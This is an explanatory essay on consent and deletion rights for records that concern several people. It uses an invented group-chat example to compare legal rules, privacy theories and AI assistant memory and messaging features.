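# Consent and deletion when data concerns several people

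## How one record comes to be about several people

Much personal data concerns more than one person. A text message has a writer and a reader and often describes a third person, a group photo shows everyone in the frame, and a phone's contact list holds the numbers of people who have never heard of the app that copies it. Each of these is a shared record, meaning stored data that describes more than one identifiable person or that more than one person made. Most consent forms and delete buttons are designed for a record that involves only one person, who agrees to its storage and may later change their mind. With a shared record, one person may want it deleted while another wants it kept.

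In an invented example, Ana writes in a group chat with two friends, Ben and Chloe, that her brother Dan has epilepsy and that she will repay Ben's 2,000 euro loan by June. Ben uses an AI assistant, which stores a summary of the message that includes both facts. Later, Ana wants the message deleted. Dan, who was never in the chat, wants his diagnosis removed. Ben wants to keep proof of the loan. Chloe has no stake in the loan or the diagnosis, but she wants the conversations she took part in to stay complete.

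Ana is the author of this record, and Ben and Chloe are its recipients. The message also describes Ben, because the loan is his. Dan is a mentioned person, someone whom the record describes although he took no part in it. A holder is anyone who stores a copy and can delete it. Each of the three friends has the thread on a phone, the messaging company may have it on its servers, and the company behind Ben's assistant has the summary. That makes four or five stored items, and deleting one leaves the others in place. The summary is also derived data, meaning something that a person or a machine produces from a record, such as a profile, an index or an inference. Nobody in the chat wrote it, and Ana may not know that it exists.

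A removal claim is a person's claim that a record, or part of it, be deleted, hidden or no longer used. A retention claim is a person's or institution's claim that it stay available. Ana and Dan make removal claims, Ben and Chloe make retention claims, and only some of these conflict. Dan needs the half of a sentence that gives the diagnosis removed, and Ben needs the half about the loan kept, so a holder could satisfy both by deleting only the diagnosis. Ana, who owes the money, wants the whole message deleted, including the promise, so her claim does conflict with Ben's. Chloe would lose a little from either removal. Dan has also never seen the message, so he can hardly ask for its deletion.

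### Made together, captured together, inferred

People make some data together, such as messages, e-mail threads and jointly edited documents. A phone bill is also shared data. Projects by IF's *When is data about multiple people?* points out that it describes the payer's family, friends and colleagues as well as the payer, including when they call and for how long. Each participant has a copy or trace of the data and can pass it on. *A Survey on Interdependent Privacy* (Humbert, Trubert and Huguenin, 2019) retells the story of Benjamin Mako Hill, who ran his own e-mail server for 15 years and then worked out that Google had most of his e-mail anyway, because the people he wrote to used Gmail. AI tools have added new ways to pass on other people's data. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, cites the case of a journalist who pasted other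 people's WhatsApp messages into a chatbot to get help with an article. It also describes meeting-notes assistants that process the voices of everyone in the room, including people who never agreed to it.

Other records include people who did nothing to create them. When one person takes a photo or syncs a phone's contacts and calendar, the data covers everyone who appears in it. Facebook's data policy, quoted by Humbert and colleagues, stated in 2019 that the company received information about users when others uploaded their contacts. The company assembled such fragments into "shadow profiles", even for people without an account. Home cameras also record people on the street. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a UK court sided with a woman whose neighbour's Ring cameras could pick up sound from as far as 20 metres away. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) describes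 that case and reviews the privacy policies of 20 makers of video doorbells and cameras. Makers that mentioned passers-by at all did so mainly in disclaimers that put the responsibility on the device's owner.

Shared data is hardest to recognise when it seems to concern only one person. Friends tend to resemble each other and relatives share genes, so facts about one allow guesses about the other. Some forms of epilepsy run in families, for example, so the remark about Dan reveals a little about Ana too. *Interdependent and Multi-Subject Privacy*, a doctoral thesis from EPFL in Lausanne, showed that a social network could also find a user from the locations that the user's friends and their friends report.

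The three kinds overlap, and researchers classify them differently. Hussain and colleagues sort the data by why it involves several people, as co-owned, correlated, familial or co-location data. Humbert and colleagues identify two root causes, data that features several people and attributes that correlate between them, and add a further route, in which someone discloses what another person entrusted to them. Ana's case may well be an example of that route, if Dan told her about his epilepsy in confidence. For deletion, the useful distinction is what a holder can delete. A holder can cut a sentence from a message that several people made, or blur a face in a photo. But when the information about Dan lies only in what his relatives' data implies, no record has his name on it, so there is nothing he can ask a holder to delete.

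### From Pope's letters to interdependent privacy

Courts faced this problem over letters long before computers. In 1741 the London bookseller Edmund Curll (spelled Curl in the case report) printed a volume of correspondence between the poet Alexander Pope and the satirist Jonathan Swift, and Pope sued. According to Lee (2026), in *A Very Bookish Feud*, Curll argued that a letter is a gift, so Pope lost his rights to it, along with ownership of the ink and paper, when he posted it. Pope replied that he no longer owned the sheets but was still the author of the words, and that only he could decide whether to print them. He relied on the Statute of Anne of 1710, the first British copyright act, although it dealt with printed books and did not mention private letters.

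Lord Chancellor Hardwicke sided with Pope on the letters that Pope had written. He said the paper might belong to the recipient, but "at most the receiver has only a joint property with the writer", and that gave nobody a licence to publish. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Pope v. Curl (1741)*, draws attention to the less often discussed half of the ruling. Pope had also objected to the printing of letters that Swift and others had written to him. Hardwicke rejected that objection, partly because the writers might have authorised the printing themselves, from copies they took before posting.

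*Pope v Curl* therefore treated a letter's paper and its words separately and gave different people a say over each. This makes it a natural starting point for Ana's message, since other people hold copies but the words remain hers. However, Pope asked the court to stop the printing of his letters, and a right to stop publication is much narrower than a right to have the recipient's copy destroyed. Swift could keep the letters he had received. The dispute was also between writers, recipients and a publisher, and people whom the letters merely described, who were in Dan's position, had no part in it.

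Privacy theory was slow to catch up, partly because its standard definition considers only one person. Alan Westin defined privacy as a right to control, edit, manage and delete information about oneself. Applied to Ana's message, this definition gives Ana, Ben and Dan each a right to manage the same sentence. From the late 2000s, researchers on social networks repeatedly ran into this problem and gave it a new name each time: collective privacy in 2009, multi-party privacy in 2010, networked privacy in 2012. The name that has lasted best is interdependent privacy, from Biczók and Chia's *Interdependent Privacy* (2013), which means that one person's privacy depends on what others disclose. They studied Facebook apps that collected data about a user's friends as well as the user.

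They modelled the choice as a game, which the 2019 survey reproduces with example payoffs. Two friends each decide whether to install such an app. If both install it, each gains 4. If only one does, that one gains 5 and the other loses 3. If neither does, both stay at 0. Installing is the better choice whatever the other friend does (4 against −3, or 5 against 0), so both install, and with these numbers both are better off than if neither had. But a friend who declines while the other installs gets nothing from the app and still loses 3. Something similar happened a few years later in the Cambridge Analytica affair. The firm paid people to take a survey and, through Facebook's settings, also collected their friends' data without the friends' agreement.

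Humbert and colleagues also mapped the citations among 93 articles on the subject. They found four clusters of research, in information security, human-computer interaction, data science and information systems, that had developed largely separately, plus eleven articles connected to none of the others. The variety of names is a result of that separation, and a reader who searches for only one will miss much of the work. The term has since spread to new settings. Liu and colleagues, including Biczók, who helped coin it, now apply it to people who never used the service.

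### The legal and technical vocabulary

European law defines personal data broadly enough to cover most of the people in the example. Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in *CHAPTER I* by Luxembourg's data protection regulator, the CNPD, defines it as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", who is called the data subject. The same information can have several data subjects, as the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). A trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked to see his script, and the examining body refused, saying it contained no personal data. The court held that information relates to a person when its content, purpose or effect links it to them, so the examiner's comments related to both the candidate and the examiner.

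By that test, the loan sentence is personal data about both Ana and Ben, and the epilepsy sentence is personal data about Dan. The court was interpreting the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR kept the core of the definition. The definition also looks likely to survive the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, though negotiations on the package were still to come.

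The controller is the body that decides why and how personal data is processed, and it must answer data subjects' requests. The GDPR does not apply to individuals acting in a purely personal or household capacity, which probably covers three friends chatting about a loan. Dan could then send a request to a company that counts as a controller, but could not use the GDPR against Chloe. Companies do not always accept the role of controller. Liu and colleagues report that Ring's terms make the doorbell's owner the controller and the company only a processor, which handles data on somebody else's behalf.

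A controller needs a legal basis for what it does with personal data, and Article 6, in the CNPD's *CHAPTER II*, lists six. Two of them matter most for shared records:

- Consent is a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement from the data subject, who may withdraw it at any time. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.
- Legitimate interest allows processing that is necessary for an interest of the controller or of someone else, unless the data subject's interests or rights outweigh it. Ben's wish to prove a debt is a plausible example.

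Health data has a stricter rule. Article 9 forbids processing it unless an exception applies, such as the data subject's explicit consent or the needs of a legal claim. Legitimate interest is not an exception. The two halves of Ana's message therefore fall under different rules.

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, write and summarise. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Assistant memory is separate from the weights and consists of notes about people that an AI assistant stores and reuses in later conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, and a mailbox consists largely of other people's words. Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory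 work?* explains that its assistant Claude saves notes under individual topics while the user is still chatting.

What an assistant saves in such notes depends on the product and its settings. Anthropic leaves saving sensitive topics off by default, according to its *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Ben's assistant saved both the loan and the epilepsy, but an assistant with that default would have saved only the loan if a diagnosis counts as sensitive.

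It is less clear whether an assistant would notice that such a note concerns Dan as well as Ben's friend Ana. Hussain and colleagues had a language model write 97 short scenarios in which someone is about to share data that exposes other people too, and questioned eight openly available models about them. Six of the eight recognised in more than 90% of cases that the data belonged to several people. That result means little, because the correct answer was always yes, so a model that says yes to everything would score 100%. Asking the models to name the other people affected is a better test, and seven of the eight scored below 74% on it. The models were versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which are much less capable than the assistants most people now use, so the scores are probably a poor guide to what Ben's assistant would do.

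## The moral grounds for removing and for keeping

An assistant that noticed Dan in Ben's notes would still need a reason to side with Dan or with Ben, and philosophers do not agree on one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have long disputed whether society should protect privacy as a convention, a moral right or a legal right. Those who accept a moral right also disagree about what it covers. For shared records, some start from the person the information describes, while others start from the person who received it, the group that shares it, the customs of the setting, or the much larger population the data might affect.

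### Control over one's own information

The most popular view is that each person has authority over information about themselves. Rickless estimates in *The right to privacy unveiled* that perhaps most philosophers who think privacy is a distinct right hold some form of this view. Marmor (2015), in *What Is the Right to Privacy?*, derives the right from the interest nearly everyone has in some control over how they present themselves to other people. That interest is secure only if people can roughly predict who will learn what about them. So for Marmor, someone violates the right by manipulating another person's surroundings, without a good enough reason, in a way that significantly reduces that person's control over what they reveal.

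Ana knew the two other members of the chat when she sent her message, so neither of them goes against her expectations by reading or keeping it. The assistant's summary does if she had no reason to think that software was taking notes. Marmor's account therefore supports her complaint about the summary better than it supports a wish to delete her message from Ben's phone.

Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, divide the right to privacy into a claim that others not access a person's information and a power to waive that claim for anyone they choose, most simply by telling them. Ana waived her claim over the loan for Ben and Chloe, but she could not waive the claim over the diagnosis, because that power is Dan's. Ben and Chloe did nothing wrong by reading a message that arrived on their phones, but Dan's claim over his diagnosis is as strong as it was before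 Ana wrote.

Like Westin's definition of privacy, this right creates problems when information describes two people. Munch and Mainz imagine identical twins. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he has a predisposition to a heart disease and posts the news. His brother Carl, who took a similar test years ago and told nobody, is furious because anyone who knows that they are twins can now work out his result. Peter claims a right to share facts about himself and Carl a right to withhold them, and only one of them can have his way. The loan raises the same conflict. Ana wants to keep her debt private. Ben may surely say that he has lent someone 2,000 euros, but he cannot prove it without naming her.

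Munch and Mainz respond by narrowing the right. They borrow the philosopher Renée Bolinger's condition that a right can impose a duty only if the people who have the duty could find out the facts it depends on. Suppose that Miles tells a friend he is worried about his brother and leaves out anything medical, but the friend has been reading medical journals and works out what is wrong. If people had a duty not to say things from which others can infer private facts, Miles would have broken it without any way of knowing. In fairness, the same strict standard would also have to apply to what people reveal about themselves, so anyone who sent a friend a beach photo would have agreed to reveal whatever the friend could infer from it, such as an early skin cancer or a row with a partner. Munch and Mainz reject both results and conclude that sharing facts about oneself does not normally violate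 anybody else's privacy. They make an exception for genes, because it is common knowledge that relatives share them, so Carl may be right.

This removes many conflicts, but not Ana's. Her message states Dan's diagnosis outright, so nobody has to infer it, and Munch and Mainz count passing on private information about third parties among the ordinary violations of privacy. The message also names both parties to the loan. The control view gives Ana and Ben equal authority over the sentence about the loan, so it offers no way to choose between their claims. Its defenders need another criterion, perhaps a comparison of what each person stands to lose.

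Menges (2024), in *The right to privacy and the deep self*, raises a different objection, which matters for deletion. Suppose a woman e-mails friends abroad to say that she has fallen in love, but her spiteful housemate has hacked the e-mail provider so that the message arrives as gibberish. The housemate has clearly interfered with how she presents herself, so Marmor would have to call this a violation of her privacy, yet nobody has learned anything about her. Deleting a record also stops information from reaching people. If Ana wiped the message from Ben's phone, she might well wrong him, but by Menges's reasoning she would not invade his privacy, so Ben needs some ground other than privacy for keeping it.

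Menges argues that personal information can be "up to us" without our making a choice about it. On his account, others have a duty not to make information about a person flow unless the flow expresses that person's deep self, roughly their stable and basic desires, and does not conflict with it. For example, a father may tell his three-year-old's grandfather that she has chickenpox because she loves it when her grandfather nurses her, even though she has never thought about the matter. Stronger reasons can override this duty. The account helps somewhat with Dan, whom nobody has asked. Ana knows her brother well enough to make a fair guess at whether he would mind. A company that has only one sentence about him can barely guess, and would do better to assume that he would mind.

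### What the recipient may keep

Ben's better claim to keep the message is that it records something that happened to him as well as to Ana. She chose to tell him when she would repay him, and he relied on it by waiting until June for his money. He could also appeal to property rights, since the message is on his own phone. That matters a good deal if Judith Thomson was right about privacy. As Marmor describes her view, privacy is only a cluster of rights derived from other rights, and Rickless lists property rights as part of the cluster.

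Roessler (2013) observes that family, friends, neighbours and employers differ partly in what each knows about a person. James Rachels and Charles Fried, as Malloggi (2017) explains, valued privacy because it helps create intimate relationships. Someone who tells a friend a secret brings the friend "within our realm of privacy", as Julie Inness puts it (quoted by Munch and Mainz), and loses no privacy by doing so. If so, what Ben knows about Ana is part of their friendship, and a right to withdraw it at will would make everything friends know about each other provisional.

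The comparison with property also helps explain why recipients like Ben feel so sure of themselves, though it doesn't justify their confidence. Kamleitner and Mitchell's *Your Data Is My Data* collects 24 short cases in which one person passed on another's information or belongings, from a roommate's diary to a borrowed pen. Drawing on earlier research, they argue that people come to think of a thing as theirs when they control it, know it well or have put work into it. A pen's ownership stays fairly clear because usually only one person can use it at a time. But any number of people can use the same data, and someone who has it on their own phone easily overlooks everyone else's stake in it.

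Kamleitner and Mitchell describe three steps in protecting someone else's data. A person has to realise that they are passing something on, recognise that others have rights to it, and then respect those rights. Ben may well have failed at the first step, if he didn't realise that letting an assistant take notes meant sharing information. Kamleitner and Mitchell drew their cases from news reports, web forums, conversations and their own lives, so the cases illustrate how people go wrong but not how often.

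In one of the cases, two people build a boat together and one of them sells it. This counts against Ben sharing the message. It also counts against Ana deleting it, since a co-owner who may not sell the boat may hardly sink it either. The comparison doesn't hold for Dan, because the diagnosis can be cut from Ana's message without any loss to Ben, whereas one owner's part of a boat can't be cut off without sinking the rest.

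The recipient's claim can be used to excuse betrayal. In *Communication Privacy Management Theory*, Petronio, Child and Hall describe Jamie, who learns from a doctor that they have gonorrhoea and confronts their partner, Quinn. Quinn tells other people, and two days later Jamie wakes up to about a dozen mocking tweets. Quinn argues that it is their health too, and that they have a right to do what they want with the information. That defence would succeed if hearing a fact made it the hearer's own.

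A defender of the recipient can reply that keeping something is different from passing it on. Under the usual norm of friendship that Munch and Mainz describe, friends share intimate things expecting that neither will make them public, and a friend who wants to post them has to ask first. That would let Ben keep the loan message and show it to a mediator, but not post it online. Cases between showing a mediator and posting online are harder to settle. Strahilevitz (2005), in *A Social Networks Theory of Privacy*, proposed that courts use research on how information travels through social networks to decide whether somebody who has shared a fact can still expect it to stay private.

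The reply gives Ben no claim to the diagnosis. He is entitled to keep Ana's words because she decided to tell him, but she had no authority to make that decision for Dan. Chloe has a real claim to a complete thread, since the conversation is part of her past too, but her claim is probably too slight to outweigh Dan's.

### Joint control

The example of Quinn and Jamie comes from the literature on communication privacy management theory, which treats both of them as owners. Sandra Petronio, who set out the theory in a 2002 book, starts from the observation that people believe they own their private information and may decide who gets it. When they tell somebody, that person becomes a co-owner, and the original owner expects them to look after the information much as a trustee would. The co-owners then need rules about who else may know, how much they may know, and who may decide to tell them.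 Petronio calls a breakdown in these rules turbulence, and people often respond by adjusting the rules.

Ana, Ben and Chloe therefore co-own the news of the loan. None of them should publish it alone or, by extension, destroy it alone. What they may do depends on what they agreed, and they probably made no agreement. Petronio and colleagues describe a study which found that people who tell friends about their mental health do not always set explicit rules and often rely on unspoken norms. According to the textbook companion site A First Look, confidants without a shared rule fall back on their own rules, which conflict in this chat.

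The theory helps Dan more. He is the original owner of the diagnosis, Ana was his co-owner, and she told others without asking him. Ben and Chloe are probably what Petronio calls reluctant confidants, people who learn a secret they never wanted to know, and such people have little reason to insist on keeping the information. There could be exceptions. A First Look describes a "confidentiality dilemma", in which a confidant has to break a confidence for the owner's good. If Ben and Chloe were about to take Dan swimming, they ought to know about his epilepsy, though they could know about it without keeping a copy.

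When co-owners cannot agree, the theory offers only more negotiation. Its defenders might let the original owner decide. That works for the diagnosis, which has one original owner, but the loan has two. The theory's vocabulary also supports both sides. A First Look calls a confidant a "shareholder" if they are fully committed to the original owner's rules, and a "stakeholder" if they deserve a say in them. Ben, with 2,000 euros at stake, is surely a stakeholder.

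A stalemate isn't neutral either. If the holder waits for everyone to agree, whoever wants to keep the record gets their way. But if any member of the chat can delete it for everyone, a person who wants it gone can act first, and the others may never get it back. The holder can lower the stakes by restricting the record, which means keeping it but blocking its use during the dispute. That is less than Ana asked for, but unlike deletion, it leaves both outcomes open.

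A deeper difficulty is that Petronio's theory describes what people believe, and people can be wrong about what they own. Their beliefs also conflict. Petronio's CPM Center explains that the person who confides expects to keep total control, while the confidant assumes co-ownership. An agreement among co-owners can also wrong someone left out of it. In a second story from Petronio and colleagues, Sam's partner cheated, told Sam's friends and asked them not to tell Sam. The friends kept the promise for months. Every co-owner followed the rule, but Sam, whom it concerned most, had no part in making it. Dan would be in much the same position if Ana, Ben and Chloe agreed among themselves to keep his diagnosis. Petronio and colleagues acknowledge that less of the research examines differences in power, which could easily decide what a lender and a borrower agree on.

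### The norms of the setting

Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy in Context* (2010) that every part of social life has norms about which information may pass between whom. Her theory does not depend on anyone owning the information. Judging a flow of information requires knowing whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes, for example in confidence. A patient can describe symptoms to a doctor without losing privacy, but the doctor violates that privacy by repeating them to the patient's employer. Nissenbaum says that information flows have contextual integrity when they follow these norms.

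The theory is more informative here because Ana's message draws on several settings. If Dan told Ana about his epilepsy because she is his sister, he did so in a setting where people expect health matters to stay in the family, and she broke that norm by repeating the diagnosis in a chat among friends. The loan is between Ana and Ben, and lenders ordinarily keep a note of what borrowers promise, so she broke no norm by telling him when she would repay him, and he breaks none by keeping that sentence. Ben should therefore delete the diagnosis and keep the sentence about the loan, whatever Ana now prefers. Strictly, a theory about flows of information barely applies to a record that nobody moves. The case for deletion is that a stored diagnosis is likely to be shared again, for instance when Ben's assistant mentions it in front of someone else.

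Beate Roessler and Dorota Mokrosinska give such norms a larger role in *Privacy and Social Interaction* (2013). They accept that privacy norms protect each person's autonomy, and add that privacy is integral to how all social relationships work. If they are right, Ana's remark also damaged her relationship with Dan, and repairing it is another reason to remove the diagnosis.

Menges objects that theories of this kind give up the intuitive idea that privacy is about personal information being up to us. Munch and Mainz point to the reply that many of the norms leave the decision to the person concerned, which is why people may post their own secrets online but their friends may not post them. These theories therefore keep a role for control, but only in settings whose norms provide for it.

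The more serious objection is that a norm can be unjust. Some families never mention epilepsy because they are ashamed of it, and others treat one member's health as everybody's business, even against his wishes. Nissenbaum presumes at first that a new practice is wrong if it breaks an established norm. She then asks who gains or loses power and freedom by it, whether it is fair, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. This is sensible, but the norms alone no longer decide the matter. Somebody has to weigh the values, and people who disagreed about the norm are likely to disagree about those too.

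In other cases no norm exists yet. People have had little time to form customs about AI assistants in group chats, so they have to reason from something familiar. Ben may write down what his friends tell him if the assistant is like his notebook, but he has repeated a confidence to an outsider if it is more like a stranger at the table. The theory does not specify which comparison to use. A holder could instead ask whether Ana and Dan would have been surprised to learn about the summary, which returns to Marmor's concern with what people can predict.

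### People who have no connection with the record

Nolan (2023), in *The Individual in EU Data Protection Law*, argues that EU data protection law treats people as separate individuals and has trouble with data about several of them. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, thinks the mistake goes further. Lawmakers and most reformers attend to what she calls the vertical relation, between a person and the company that collects their data. But companies collect data mainly for horizontal relations, among people who share some feature, because they can apply what they learn from one person to everyone like them. The LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* gives the example of a woman who lets Google collect her data and so helps it profile and act on other women, other Millennials, other cat lovers and other people who let their phone batteries die.

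Viljoen makes the point with an invented company that sells tattoo-recognition software to the police, who use it to pick out possible gang members. In one version, the company trains the software on photographs that the authorities took of prisoners, including a man called Adam. If Adam had a right to refuse, he would probably use it, and his photograph could not then lead the police to another man with the same tattoo. In the other version, Adam has left his gang and regrets joining. He uploads the picture to a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels it as a gang sign, hoping to help identify other members. The company then buys the website. Adam consented and approves of the result, so his rights do not protect the other man, who faces the police because of data he never gave.

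Viljoen concludes that everyone to whom data may be applied has an interest in its collection, whoever it came from, and that one person's consent or refusal cannot represent that interest. She argues that collecting data is wrong when it creates or worsens unequal relations between people, as well as when it injures a person's autonomy. She wants democratic institutions to decide what data companies may collect and for what purposes.

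Viljoen's argument bears on the company behind Ben's assistant. If that company used its stored notes to predict which customers will fall ill or repay late, people with epilepsy and people with debts would have a stake in the practice, and deleting the note about Dan would not help them. The argument does almost nothing to settle the quarrel over one message in a group chat, and Viljoen does not offer it for that.

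Barocas and Levy (2020), in *Privacy Dependencies*, link the two scales. They conclude that privacy is neither an individual choice nor an individual value, and they distinguish the ways it depends on other people. Some dependencies arise from ties, as when Ben and Chloe learn about Dan from his sister. Some arise from similarity, as when an insurer sets a person's premium using the records of similar people. Others arise from difference. If most people answer a question, an observer may think worse of anyone who declines, and a person's attempts to hide may make them stand out more. A removal claim can backfire in this way, since Ben can infer from a gap in the thread that Ana wanted something gone.

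The distinction is useful mainly because each mechanism needs its own remedy. Social norms and duties of confidence can restrain Ana, because she knows she is talking about her brother. They do little about difference, because people whose openness makes someone else look suspicious usually don't know it. Natalie Ram, who reviewed the article for the legal site Jotwell, reports that Barocas and Levy would handle those cases by restricting mass data collection. They also warn against asking individuals to protect everyone else's privacy when they can barely protect their own.

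The usual objection to collective rule is that it can override the individual. A majority might decide that records about epilepsy are useful for road safety and keep Dan's against his will. It is also unclear who would speak for the collective. Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), in *Group Privacy*, ask whether privacy might belong to a group as such and not only to its members. Their contributors consider quite different groups, from political collectives to groups created by an algorithm. People grouped by an algorithm may not know that the group exists, let alone appoint anyone to represent it.

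One reply is to allow collective rules only to add protection. Munch and Mainz suggest treating these dependencies somewhat like pollution, as a burden on third parties that the state may limit by banning unreasonably risky activities. Such a rule could forbid the assistant's company from profiling people by illness, and Dan would keep his claim to have his diagnosis removed. It would not satisfy someone who wants the collective to be able to insist on keeping data, for example for medical research. In that case, the collective's claim would again conflict with the individual's.

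Angel and Calo raise a different doubt in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*. If scholars study every harm that involves information, from discrimination to misinformation, as a privacy problem, it becomes hard to say what the concept of privacy contributes. This criticism applies more to the label "privacy" than to Viljoen's argument, because she presents her theory as one of data governance and her central complaint is that data can make people less equal.

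### Time, ended friendships and withdrawn consent

A removal claim need not weaken with time. Dan's diagnosis will be as true in ten years as it is now, and he may mind as much. Other people's reasons for keeping the data change more. Until June, Ben has a strong reason to keep the loan sentence. Once Ana has repaid him and nothing is left to dispute, that reason is nearly gone, and little weighs against her wish to delete the message. Chloe's reason may grow stronger, because old conversations often mean more to people later. How widely information has spread probably matters more than its age. If thirty people already know about Dan's epilepsy, deleting one copy achieves little, though he has no less right to ask for it.

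If Ana and Ben fall out, the five views support different conclusions. Those who tie privacy to relationships can say that Ben knew intimate things about Ana because they were friends, and that this reason has now lapsed. Under joint control, Ana and Ben would have to renegotiate the rules, but they are no longer speaking. On the recipient's side, the friendship was still part of Ben's life even though it ended. The duty of confidence continues after the friendship ends. One of Kamleitner and Mitchell's cases is a person who puts a former partner's private pictures online in revenge for a break-up, and it would be odd to think that the break-up made this permissible. The end of the friendship therefore strengthens Ana's claim to have photos and confidences removed. It weakens her claim to have the record of the loan removed, since Ben can no longer count on her goodwill and needs the proof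 more.

Ana also agreed at the start, by sending the message. Those who defend control distinguish waiving a right, which means deliberately giving permission, from forfeiting it, which means losing it without intending to. If sending a message forfeited the right, she would have nothing left to withdraw, and friends could do as they liked with any secret. If she only waived it, she allowed Ben and Chloe to read the message, but not necessarily to keep it for good or copy it into another company's system. The law has its own rules about withdrawing consent, but morally it seems fair that she may withdraw permission for whatever has not happened yet.

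The loan sentence is different because it is also a promise. A promise creates a duty, and the person it was made to, here Ben, is the one who can release the promiser from it. Ana can regret telling Ben that she would repay him by June, but regret does not cancel the promise, and destroying the only evidence of it comes uncomfortably close to cancelling it. This seems a better reason for siding with Ben than any theory of privacy offers, and it holds whichever theory is correct.

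Withdrawing consent cannot make Ben forget. Consent applies to things people do, such as reading, copying and repeating, and a person cannot stop knowing something on request. Deletion leaves Ben with a memory, which fades, proves very little, and cannot be searched or forwarded. This benefits Dan, because Ben's vague recollection that Ana's brother had some illness threatens him much less than a dated sentence with his name in it. But the same limits make Ben's memory of the promise a poor substitute for the message. The assistant's notes are different because a company can, at least in principle, delete them entirely, so it cannot claim, as Ben can, that it is unable to forget.

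## Whose consent counts

Ben gave the only permission for the summary of Ana's message when he switched his assistant on. Ana and Chloe had no say, and Dan did not know there was anything to consent to. Laws and products use three different rules to decide whether Ben's permission was enough. Under a one-party rule, any one person involved can permit the use of a shared record. Under an all-party rule, everyone has to agree. Under an own-part rule, people can agree only to the use of data about themselves, so Ben's permission covers only the data about him.

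### One person's permission

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing their contents. Section 2702 allows disclosure if either the sender or a recipient lawfully consents. If Ben asked the messaging company to send the thread to a mediator, the company could do so over Ana's objection. Chloe could make the same request, although the loan has nothing to do with her. Since the consent covers the whole message, the mediator would receive Dan's diagnosis along with Ana's promise. The protection weakens as a group grows, because any member of a two-hundred-person chat can consent to the release of everything in it. The Act permits disclosure but doesn't require it, so the company may decline.

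American law treats recording in much the same way. The federal Wiretap Act lets a participant in a call record it without telling the others, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong, and most states follow that rule. The usual defence of the rule is that the listener could repeat the conversation anyway. In *United States v. White* (1971), a case about a police informant who wore a hidden transmitter, four Supreme Court justices reasoned that anyone who confides in another person risks being reported, and that the transmitter does not make that risk much worse. Justice Harlan dissented because he thought people would speak less freely if they had to suspect that every remark was being recorded.

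The same disagreement came back in August 2026, when OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple Messages on a Mac, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) lists OpenAI's suggested prompts, including one that asks ChatGPT to find birthdays in the messages and add them to the calendar. That request is almost entirely about other people. The user has to install the plugin and grant it several permissions, including full disk access, but the other people in the conversations do not have to do anything, and nobody notifies them.

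OpenAI says that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, builds no index of the message history, and keeps the resulting conversations on the user's computer by default (Sataua, 2026, *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*). If a user chooses to store a conversation in the cloud, any message content in it follows the same retention rules as the rest of the conversation and may be used in the memories that ChatGPT keeps there. So if Ben asks what Ana promised him, ChatGPT reads a thread that also contains Dan's diagnosis, and whether a copy ends up on OpenAI's servers depends on a setting that only Ben controls.

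"Local" also describes where the conversation is stored, not where it is processed. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* points out that the plugin reads the message database on the Mac, but the model does the summarising. OpenAI's release notes did not specify which parts of a conversation are sent out for processing. That question matters more for Ana than where the conversation is stored, since a company can process her words without keeping them, and she has agreed to neither.

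According to iClarified (2026), ChatGPT by default sends a message only after the user has approved the text and the recipient. A user can waive this for a particular chat, though OpenAI warns that doing so removes the final check. These sensible precautions protect Ben from sending messages he did not mean to send, but nothing comparable protects Ana from having her messages read.

Critics disagree about how bad this is. Paul Walsh, a security specialist whom Sataua interviewed, compares the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thinks that is too strong, because spyware works without the user's permission and this feature is off until the user turns it on. He still thinks it adds significant risk to a channel people have regarded as secure. Their dispute is partly about whose permission matters. Walsh objects that the plugin acts without Ana's knowledge, though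 Richardson is right that it has Ben's permission.

Defenders can also say that Ben could always have taken a screenshot or pasted the thread into a chatbot. In the Jerusalem Post opinion column *When your AI reads someone else's messages too*, Esti Peshin accepts this but argues that scale makes a difference, since a screenshot shows one message that somebody chose, while the plugin can reach back through everything two people have ever written to each other. Peshin's argument seems the better one, and it also weakens the reasoning in *White*. People who confide in a friend do accept that the friend may talk, but they also rely, mostly without thinking about it, on nobody going through ten years of messages to find one remark. Much of their protection came from the effort that would take, which the plugin removes.

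Some professionals now treat the other person's software as a separate risk. The law firm Holland & Hart advises lawyers to discuss with clients whether third parties, including AI tools, have access to the devices they use, and to avoid text messages for highly sensitive matters. A lawyer can have that conversation, but Ana would find it odd to ask Ben and Chloe what they have installed before telling them about her brother.

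### Everybody's permission

About a dozen US states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, require the consent of everyone in a private conversation before anyone records it, though the details and exceptions vary. A group chat is already a record, so these laws would matter to Ana only if she had said the same things on a call. Ben would then have needed her consent and Chloe's to record it, but not Dan's, because Dan was not on the call. An all-party rule protects only the people in the conversation, not the people they talk about, so it does no better than the one-party rule on the point that matters most in this example.

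All-party consent also gives everyone a veto, whatever they have at stake. Chloe could stop Ben recording Ana's promise because she dislikes the sound of her own voice. In practice, few people object. Callers are told that the call is being recorded, and those who stay on the line have normally agreed to it. This keeps the rule workable, but someone who needs to be in the meeting hardly has a free choice.

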